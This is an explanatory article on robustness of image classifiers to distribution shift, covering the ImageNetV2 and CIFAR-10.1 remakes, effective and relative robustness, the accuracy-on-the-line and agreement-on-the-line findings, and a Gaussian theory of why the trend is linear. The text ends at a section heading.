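# Accuracy on the line and pretraining data diversity as the source of robustness to distribution shift

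## Distribution shift and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine learning model's training data and the data it is later tested or used on. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on pictures held out of training. When the held-out pictures come from the same source as the training set, high accuracy is good evidence of how the classifier will do on further pictures from that source, but weaker evidence of how it will do on pictures from elsewhere. Accuracy often falls when the source changes, and the less it falls, the more robust the model is.

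Since 2019, researchers have tested hundreds of models on such changes of source. A model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data, and most methods designed to improve robustness leave a model close to that trend. Training on broader data has often improved robustness more. The best-known example is CLIP, a group of image models that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions and released in 2021. Whether models gain this kind of robustness just by becoming more capable depends on what produces it. To study that, researchers need a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

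Wildlife monitoring provides an example of distribution shift. Ecologists use camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and classifiers that identify the animals in the photos. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes about 203,000 such photos from 323 cameras, with 182 possible species labels. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on photos from more than 200 of the cameras and measured its macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photos from those cameras and 31.0 on photos from other cameras. The cameras were split between training and test sets at random, so the new sites were probably no harder on average, and most of the drop should come from the change of camera.

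Lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each species appears all differ from one camera to the next. A fixed camera always shows the same scenery, so a model could learn to associate a particular clearing with deer. That would be a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which stand on green pasture so often that a model may predict "cow" mainly from the grass.

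Koh and colleagues describe such shifts as changes in a mixture. Each camera d has its own distribution of labelled photos, P_d. The training distribution is a weighted sum of these, Σ q_d P_d, and the test distribution is the same sum with different weights. In the wildlife case, all the test weight falls on cameras that had zero weight in training. In other cases, the same groups appear in training and test data in different proportions, and a model may do badly on a group that was scarce in training. For instance, a classifier of toxic online comments reached 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the group of comments where it did worst.

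In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that had found harsh materials useful on factory floors and then used them in an office. They wanted a model under shift to perform well often, and to recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person for help. More recently, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) calls the subject a central research challenge. The measures below are based on accuracy, so they capture whether a model performs well under shift but not whether it recognises when it is performing badly. A model can be accurate on shifted data and still be wrongly confident about its remaining errors.

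### The test sets

A robustness experiment needs two test sets. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the reference training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with data from a different source.

Researchers can create a distribution shift in two ways. They can alter existing test pictures, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, which makes a synthetic shift. They then know exactly what changed and can apply the same change to any picture. Or they can collect other real pictures and leave them unmodified, which makes a natural shift. The differences are then harder to specify, but they are closer to what a model encounters in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because most earlier work had tested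 only synthetic shifts, and success on those need not carry over to natural ones.

A handful of image datasets recur throughout the research:

- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it. CIFAR-10-C is a synthetic variant with 19 kinds of alteration.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its usual training set has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the annual contest built on it, which began in 2010.
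- ImageNetV2 is a remake of the ImageNet test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and obtained 10,000 new photographs. They also remade the CIFAR-10 test set, with 2,000 pictures.
- ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, gave the workers randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and 113 of the 313 object classes overlap with ImageNet's.
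- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, among them paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected exactly what ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found them through image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name.
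- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. For this set Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures, deleted those that a widely used network called ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest. They estimate human accuracy at about 90%.
- WILDS is the collection of ten datasets to which the camera-trap photos belong. It also includes satellite images from later years than the training data (FMoW) and tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17). On the tissue slides, accuracy at spotting tumours fell from 93.2% to 70.3%.

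These shifts vary widely in severity. On ImageNetV2, whose collectors tried to avoid any shift, models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Some of that loss may come from how the new pictures were selected. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in the selection. On ObjectNet the drop was 40–45%. ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because they defeated one particular network, so a low score there partly reflects that choice.

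A drop in accuracy would mean little if the new pictures were mislabelled or unrecognisable. Taori and colleagues therefore used only natural test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly. They also cite an experiment in which humans were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original. For test sets that cover only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed ID accuracy on the same classes, so that both accuracies were measured on the same task.

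### Why OOD accuracy alone misleads

Ranking models by OOD accuracy doesn't isolate robustness, because standard accuracy is a confounder, a third factor that raises OOD accuracy whether or not a model has any special resistance to the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second model ranks higher by OOD accuracy because it is better at the task in general, even though it loses 14 points under the shift and the first model loses only five.

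Measuring robustness requires knowing the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model at a given ID accuracy, because the size of the drop also varies with accuracy. When Recht and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR-10 models on their remade test set, the best one fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network fell by 11, from 88.5% to 77.5%. The better model had no special defence against this shift. A program that guesses at random has no drop, since it scores about 10% on both test sets.

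Researchers estimate this by plotting the ID accuracy of many ordinary models against their OOD accuracy and fitting a line. A line fitted to raw percentages can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to unscaled CIFAR-10 accuracies would give a model with 40% on the old test set about −5% on the new one. To avoid this, researchers usually rescale both axes with one of two transformations before fitting the line.

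The logit of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 50% has logit 0, 90% has logit 2.2 and 99% has logit 4.6. The probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The probits of the same three accuracies are 0, 1.28 and 2.33. Both transformations spread the accuracies between 0 and 1 over the whole number line and stretch differences near the ends. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale it covers almost four times the distance from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues use the logit. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use the probit and report that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is substantially closer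 to a straight line with either scaling.

### Effective and relative robustness

The baseline fit, written β, is the line that results when researchers fit only standard models. For ImageNet, Taori and colleagues used 78 networks that had seen no data beyond the usual 1,000-class training set and whose designers had not aimed at robustness. They transformed both accuracies, fitted a straight line and converted its predictions back into percentages. With slope a and intercept b, the fit is

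logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

where x is a model's ID accuracy and β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from it. The effective robustness of a model f is its actual OOD accuracy minus the expected one:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is. A positive ρ means the model is more accurate under the shift than the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

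Suppose, as an invented example, that the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5, and that a model has 75% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy. The logit of 0.75 is ln 3, or about 1.10. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives about 0.49, which is the logit of about 62% accuracy. The model's effective robustness is therefore 70 − 62 = +8 points. For the two models compared earlier, the same line predicts OOD accuracy of about 68% for the one with 80% ID accuracy and about 81% for the one with 90%, so the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −5.

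Effective robustness depends on the choice of reference models and ID test set, and the right ID test set is not obvious for a model like CLIP that learned from the open web. Taori and colleagues also warn that on other shifts the baseline might depend on more than ID accuracy, such as a model's architecture. Effective robustness is also limited by the baseline. On the invented line, a model with 95% ID accuracy has an expected OOD accuracy of about 90%, so its effective robustness cannot exceed about 10 points. Small values may be noise. Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of up to plus or minus one point for an accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures, so half a point of effective robustness for a single model on ImageNetV2 could be chance.

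Effective robustness does not settle whether a robustness method is worth using. A robustness method is any training technique, architecture or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) meant to raise OOD accuracy. For a model f′ that someone made by applying such a method to a model f, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as the change in OOD accuracy:

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

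Suppose that the invented model with 75% ID and 70% OOD accuracy came from applying a method to a standard model with 85% ID accuracy. The line predicts about 74% OOD accuracy for that starting model. The method then produced 8 points of effective robustness but a relative robustness of −4 points, and it made the model less accurate on both test sets. Relative robustness (τ) can also be positive when there is no effective robustness. Replacing a standard model at 75% ID accuracy with a larger standard one at 85% would raise OOD accuracy from 62% to 74%, but any other route to 85% would be expected to bring the same gain. A useful robustness method has to make both numbers positive, so that OOD accuracy rises and exceeds what the new ID accuracy predicts.

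A model can improve on one measure of robustness while getting worse on another. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors, had this effect in the ImageNet-R experiments of Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. A plain ResNet-50 had 92.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 36.1% on the renditions. An adversarially trained version had 74.9% and 31.4%. The gap between the two test sets narrowed from 56.0 points to 43.5 because accuracy fell more on ordinary photographs than on renditions. Relative robustness was −4.7 points, so the plain network would have been the better choice for classifying paintings or toys.

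## Surveys of hundreds of models: out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy

Research on the link between ID and OOD accuracy began with a worry about overfitting. By 2018, researchers had spent nearly ten years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, and some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting those images. Testing the classifiers on new images collected in the same way could show whether this had happened. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set and ran 30 models on it. A year later they did the same for ImageNet.

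### The rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web images filed under about 75,000 search keywords. To build a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and gathered new pictures in the same proportions. Matching the ten classes alone would not have been enough, because the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", and a set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. One author selected pictures, as students had for the original, and a second checked the selections, as the original researchers had. They removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the new pictures during collection.

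Recht and colleagues took the photographs for ImageNetV2, their remake of ImageNet, from the image-hosting site Flickr, as the original team had. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected those that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then sampled ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

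Every model lost accuracy on the remakes. Widely used CIFAR-10 networks fell from about 93% to 85%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models barely changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and the top model slipped only from first to third. In raw percentages, a straight line described the relation well:

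CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so a gain of one point on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting as the main cause of the drop. Later models followed more years of tuning on the old pictures, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less than earlier models. The ranking carried over to the new test set because the better models had mostly become better at the task, and not just at the old test pictures. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a milder kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would also preserve the ranking.

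Their preferred explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder, although the difference was difficult to detect. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding half of the new pictures to the training set raised one model's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best.

On ImageNet, the size of the accuracy drop depended heavily on how the pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most-selected pictures in each class, models did 2.1 points better than on the original test set. The models' accuracies followed a straight line in all three new test sets.

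*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matched version was also flawed. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping fair and two-headed coins ten times each, then keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time. The two groups have identical records, but the coins are still different. With only about ten workers per picture, some Flickr pictures got a high selection frequency by luck, and this happened more often than in ImageNet, which had already been filtered for quality. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the remake. Correcting for this bias gave the estimate cited earlier of a remaining drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

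Part of the drop may also come from scoring. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, but the standard test accepts only one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the ImageNetV2 drop to that dataset's higher share of such pictures.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) counted any valid label as correct and compared the models with people. Five of the authors studied the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 pictures from each test set. Each person's two scores differed by at most one point, and the best labeller scored 97.3% on ImageNet and 96.5% on ImageNetV2. Models still lost 5 to 8 points. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Five expert labellers are a small sample, and Engstrom and colleagues' crowd workers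 selected the new pictures less often, so ImageNetV2 may be harder for untrained people. Still, the result shows that high accuracy on ImageNet does not have to come with a drop on ImageNetV2.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is similar but more limited. Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the roughly 5% of pictures that models found hardest in each test set. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the pictures from the new test set, but there were only 115 of these.

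### A survey of 3,000 models

The remakes are mild shifts, and most of the models tested on them were convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. Miller and colleagues asked how widely the linear pattern holds. Existing theory gave little reason to expect one. It typically bounds the change in accuracy by a distance d between the two distributions:

|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d

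With d = 0.2, for instance, the bound allows two models with 90% ID accuracy to have OOD accuracies as far apart as 70% and 100%.

For each pair of datasets, the survey followed three steps:

1. Train many models on the ID data, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and the random starting point.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and an OOD test set.
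3. Plot the two accuracies against each other on probit scales and look for a line.

The whole study involved more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. For each of the main shifts, the table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean every model falls exactly on the line.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
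| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second remake | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another image benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | Same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
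| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The linear relationship also holds for some shifts other than remade test sets. For the satellite images, the OOD score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst, yet the fit is nearly as tight as for CIFAR-10.1. The fit is much weaker for the wildlife photos, where an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Models pretrained on ImageNet also follow a different line there from models trained from scratch. Some other shifts, such as the Camelyon17 tissue slides, gave no precise line.

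R² can also flatter a fit. When models range from very poor to excellent, a line can account for nearly all of the variation and still miss individual models by an amount that matters. Miller and colleagues therefore also stated a stricter conjecture. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, they proposed that fixed numbers a and b exist such that every model f with standard training satisfies

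|acc_OOD(f) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) + b)| ≤ 0.01

If the conjecture holds, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the training set without a robustness method. The survey supports the conjecture for the models it covered but doesn't prove it for all such models.

### What moves a model along the line

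Miller and colleagues then varied several aspects of training separately. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test. In one experiment, they varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, including model size, regularisation (which discourages overfitting) and the optimisation algorithm. In another, they tested networks after every pass through the training data. In a third, they trained networks on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the training set. These changes affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. The same pattern appeared on CINIC-10, simulated fog, YCB-Objects and the satellite images.

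The result for training set size matters most for explaining where robustness comes from. A network trained on a small sample of CIFAR-10 is less accurate on both test sets, and the line for fully trained networks predicts its accuracy on the shifted one. More pictures from the same source therefore raise OOD accuracy without creating effective robustness. If the training data of a model like CLIP does create effective robustness, the cause must be something other than a larger number of similar pictures.

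Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that two older methods, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, follow the same accuracy line as neural networks on CIFAR-10 with simulated fog. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so neither works much like a neural network. An explanation of the line therefore cannot rest on something peculiar to neural networks, and the theory that Miller and colleagues offer starts from the shape of the data.

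### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Fitting the accuracy line requires labeled OOD data, and anyone with those labels could measure a model's OOD accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for OOD labels by using agreement, the share of pictures to which two models give the same label, whether or not it is right. Measuring agreement requires only the models' predictions.

One study measured how often many pairs of neural networks agreed on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement on probit scales. Where accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, and the two lines nearly coincided. For CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. Where accuracy did not follow a tight line, as on the Camelyon17 tissue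 slides, agreement didn't either (R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement).

This match is surprising because two models can agree by making the same mistake. If a shift led all models to the same wrong answers, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. The match also seems specific to neural networks. Pairs of random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers often have a linear trend in agreement, but its slope and intercept differ from those of the accuracy line.

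The simplest version of the resulting method fits a line to the agreement rates and applies it to a model's ID accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network with 93% ID accuracy, the probit of 0.93 is 1.476. Multiplying by 0.857 and subtracting 0.205 gives 1.06, the probit of about 85.5%. Recht and colleagues had measured about 85% on CIFAR-10.1 for networks of that accuracy, using labels that this calculation does not need.

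A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular models agree. Write z for an accuracy or agreement rate on the probit scale. If both kinds of rate follow the same line with slope a, then for any two models h and h′

½ [z_OOD(h) + z_OOD(h′)] = z_OOD(h, h′) + a · {½ [z_ID(h) + z_ID(h′)] − z_ID(h, h′)}

where z(h, h′) stands for the pair's agreement. The OOD accuracies on the left are the only unknowns. Each pair of models supplies one equation, and three models are enough to solve for all of them.

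ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points for CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 for ImageNetV2 and 1.3 for the satellite images. The error was 3.9 points for CIFAR-10.2, where the fit was tight but the slopes of the two lines differed by a statistically significant amount. It was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photos. The main competing method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), finds the confidence level above which the share of ID predictions matches ID accuracy, then counts how many OOD predictions exceed that level. ATC was slightly better on ImageNetV2 but was off by about 12 points on both Camelyon17 and the wildlife photos. ALine-D users can also tell when an estimate may be unreliable by checking whether agreement follows a line.

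Label-free estimation in general has done less well in later benchmarks. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators, including the agreement-based one, with 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. Most did well on synthetic corruptions, the shifts that earlier work had used most, but generally failed on natural shifts. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller comparison without the agreement method, found that ATC's estimates were off by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.1 but by 41.6 on Office-31, a dataset with pictures from three domains. The paper's own method, which uses the network's raw output scores to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right, reduced the Office-31 error to 7.8 points, which is still too large for many decisions about whether to deploy a model.

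Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement is also harder with pretrained models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that developers often make several classifiers by lightly adjusting the same pretrained model. These classifiers may share many errors and so agree too often on OOD data, which would make the accuracy estimate too high.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes that every estimator has to make assumptions. The same unlabelled pictures are compatible with many sets of true labels, and a model's accuracy depends on which set is correct. Work from 2026 still treats the problem as open. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the evaluated model's outputs become less reliable under shift, and uses a second, more broadly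 trained model as a guide. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) objects that most methods make strong assumptions about the source of the shift, when in practice the population and data quality can change together.

### What a survey can and cannot show

A line fitted to existing models can predict the out-of-distribution accuracy of another model of the same kind. The best network in the 2018 CIFAR-10 study had 97.1% accuracy on the original test set. A year later, Recht and colleagues added a newer network with 98.4%. The 2018 line, fitted to raw percentages, predicts 93.9% for the newer network on CIFAR-10.1, but the network scored 95.5%. The prediction was 1.6 points too low, and a line through raw percentages is least reliable near the top of the scale. On shifts where models fall close to the line, developers can also choose among ordinary models by taking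 the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

But a classifier can leave the line, and Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with random guesses is enough to do it. On the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy line of Baek and colleagues, a model with 95% ID accuracy has about 88% OOD accuracy. If it guesses at random among the ten classes half of the time, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and about 49%. The line predicts only 43.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the mixture has an effective robustness of about 5 points, although it is much worse than the original on both test sets. Apart from such mixtures, Miller and colleagues knew of no model trained only on the ID data that departed far from the line on the shifts with tight fits. The human labellers on ImageNetV2 are a more useful exception, since they combined high accuracy with almost no drop.

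The survey's support for causal claims depends on what the researchers varied. They deliberately changed training time and the size of the training sample, so we can reasonably conclude that these factors move a model along the line on the shifts tested. For most of the models they kept the source of the training data fixed, so the line cannot be used to predict the effect of a different source. Finding one exceptional model would not establish that effect either. CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet classifier in its training images, use of captions, training objective and amount of data, and a scatter plot cannot separate the effects of these differences. Separating them requires experiments that train new models and change one factor at a time.

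## Theories of why the trend is linear

A theory of the accuracy line has to explain both why models usually lose accuracy under a shift and why their OOD accuracy can often be predicted from their ID accuracy to within about a point. The standard theory of learning under distribution shift addresses only the size of the drop in accuracy. Its basic result is the domain adaptation bound from the previous section, which limits the change in accuracy to a distance d between the two distributions. One choice for d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. The probability of the event "model f labels the picture correctly" is the model's accuracy, so accuracy cannot change by more than d.

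The bound does not predict a line because d has to cover every event, including the failures of the model that the shift hurts most, and because the bound does not relate one model's accuracy to another's. The outcomes it allows form a band on the plot around the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. On ImageNetV2, where some models lost 14 points, the band has to extend at least 14 points above and below the diagonal. A smaller d narrows the band towards the diagonal, but Miller and colleagues point out that the real trend lines lie elsewhere. The distributions of photographs and sketches hardly overlap, so d is close to 1 for them and the bound rules out almost nothing.

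Newer bounds use other distances. *TRACE* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Its worked example is a simple regression whose inputs all move by the same vector. The true change in error and the main term of the bound both grow in proportion to the length of that vector. Such a bound can track the increase in error as a shift grows, but it does not relate one model's accuracy to another's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that low error on the training distribution never guarantees low error on every other distribution, so any guarantee needs an assumption connecting the two.

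The theories that do produce a line add the assumption that models differ in a single number. Recht and colleagues proposed an early one alongside ImageNetV2. In their theory, each picture has a hardness, which follows a bell curve in each test set, and each model has one skill level. Suppose a model with skill s labels a picture of hardness h correctly with probability Φ(s − h). If hardness has mean m and standard deviation w, the model's accuracy is Φ((s − m) / √(1 + w²)). The probit of this accuracy is a linear function of s on both test sets, so the two probits are linear functions of each other. But it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in a picture, and the linear relationship follows mostly from assuming a single skill level. Miller and colleagues started from a distribution of data instead.

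### A Gaussian model of the shift

Their model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a point with n coordinates. The points of the first class form a round Gaussian cloud centred on μ, and those of the second form an identical cloud centred on −μ. The standard deviation is σ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + cΔ and σ′ = γσ

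The factor α scales the distance between the two centres, and γ scales the noise. Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and c is the size of the push in that direction.

A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of θ·x. Measured along θ, each class is an ordinary bell curve, so the classifier's accuracy is

acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

Putting in the shifted values and taking probits gives

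Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (c/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. Only the second term, which depends on the angle between θ and Δ, can take a classifier off that line. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues limits its size. If θ does not depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (c/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

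The deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, a random push often points roughly along θ or against it. In n dimensions, the push is spread over n perpendicular directions, so its component along any one of them is typically about 1/√n of its length, or 0.003 when n is 100,000. The push is as long as before, but nearly all of it is in directions that don't affect the classifier.

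Miller and colleagues simulated this with n = 100,000, α = 0.7, γ = 1, c = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.032. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by α gives 1.15, which corresponds to an expected OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. The random term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, which moves the accuracy by about one percentage point. The theorem gives a looser guarantee that the accuracy lies between roughly 84.5% and 90% with 95% probability. Covering 1,000 classifiers at once widens the margin only from 0.14 to 0.23 on the probit scale, because the margin depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

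The theorem applies to every linear classifier trained only on ID data, since those data contain no information about Δ. Changing the loss function, penalty or sample size changes θ, and therefore the ID accuracy, but doesn't change the slope α/γ. This fits the survey's finding that training time and sample size move models along the line. In this theoretical model, no training technique that uses only ID data, including one designed for robustness, can raise a linear classifier noticeably above the line. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

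### What breaks the line

The theorem requires Δ to be random. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can instead choose a Δ that points directly against them. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a Δ only 3% as long as the random one. It lowers the targeted classifier's probit by about 0.47, so a classifier expected to reach 87.5% accuracy would reach about 75%, while classifiers with other weights lose less. The counterpart in real images is the adversarial example, the kind of altered picture used in adversarial training. In one common test, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks label 0–10% of such pictures correctly. Networks trained to resist them can label about 65% correctly, along with 91% of unaltered pictures, a combination that no line fitted to the ordinary networks would predict.

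A change in the data's covariance also breaks the line, unless the shift multiplies the whole covariance by one constant. The covariance describes how much the data vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. When the data vary more in some directions than others, adding equal noise in every direction increases the smaller variances by a larger factor. For example, if one coordinate has variance 0.5 and another has variance 0.005, adding noise of variance 0.125 to both increases the first variance by a quarter and makes the second 26 times as large. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy then falls to about 93% if it relies on the first coordinate, or about 63% if it relies on the second. A robustness method can help under such a shift. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, a stronger penalty on the squared size of the weights raised OOD accuracy because it discouraged classifiers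 from relying on the low-variance coordinates.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each pixel had given one of the worst fits in their survey. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary much more in broad patches of light and dark than in fine detail, and independent noise swamps the detail. They compared this with noise of similar magnitude that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. For the same models, R² was 0.44 with the independent noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. This is good evidence for the theory, because the experiment changed the property that should matter if the theory is right. But it covers only one dataset, and 0.93 is still a looser fit than the 0.99 or more on the CIFAR-10 remakes, so covariance probably isn't the whole explanation.

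Training data from another distribution can move classifiers off the line in a more useful way. If some of the data contain information about Δ, the classifier's weights can tilt towards it, making the second term of the equation positive. With the simulation's values and ID accuracy held at 95%, a cosine of only 0.01 between θ and Δ raises OOD accuracy from 87.5% to about 90.5%, which is an effective robustness of 3 points. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution whose centre included the same shift along Δ. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers trained with each amount of extra data fell roughly on a separate line.

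In the Gaussian model, examples from the original distribution carry no information about the shift, however many there are. This is a reason the source of the training data might matter when the amount does not. The model doesn't establish that CLIP's training data worked this way, since its shift is a single vector and nobody knows the corresponding description of the shift from ImageNet to sketches.

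### Models that succeed on the same pictures

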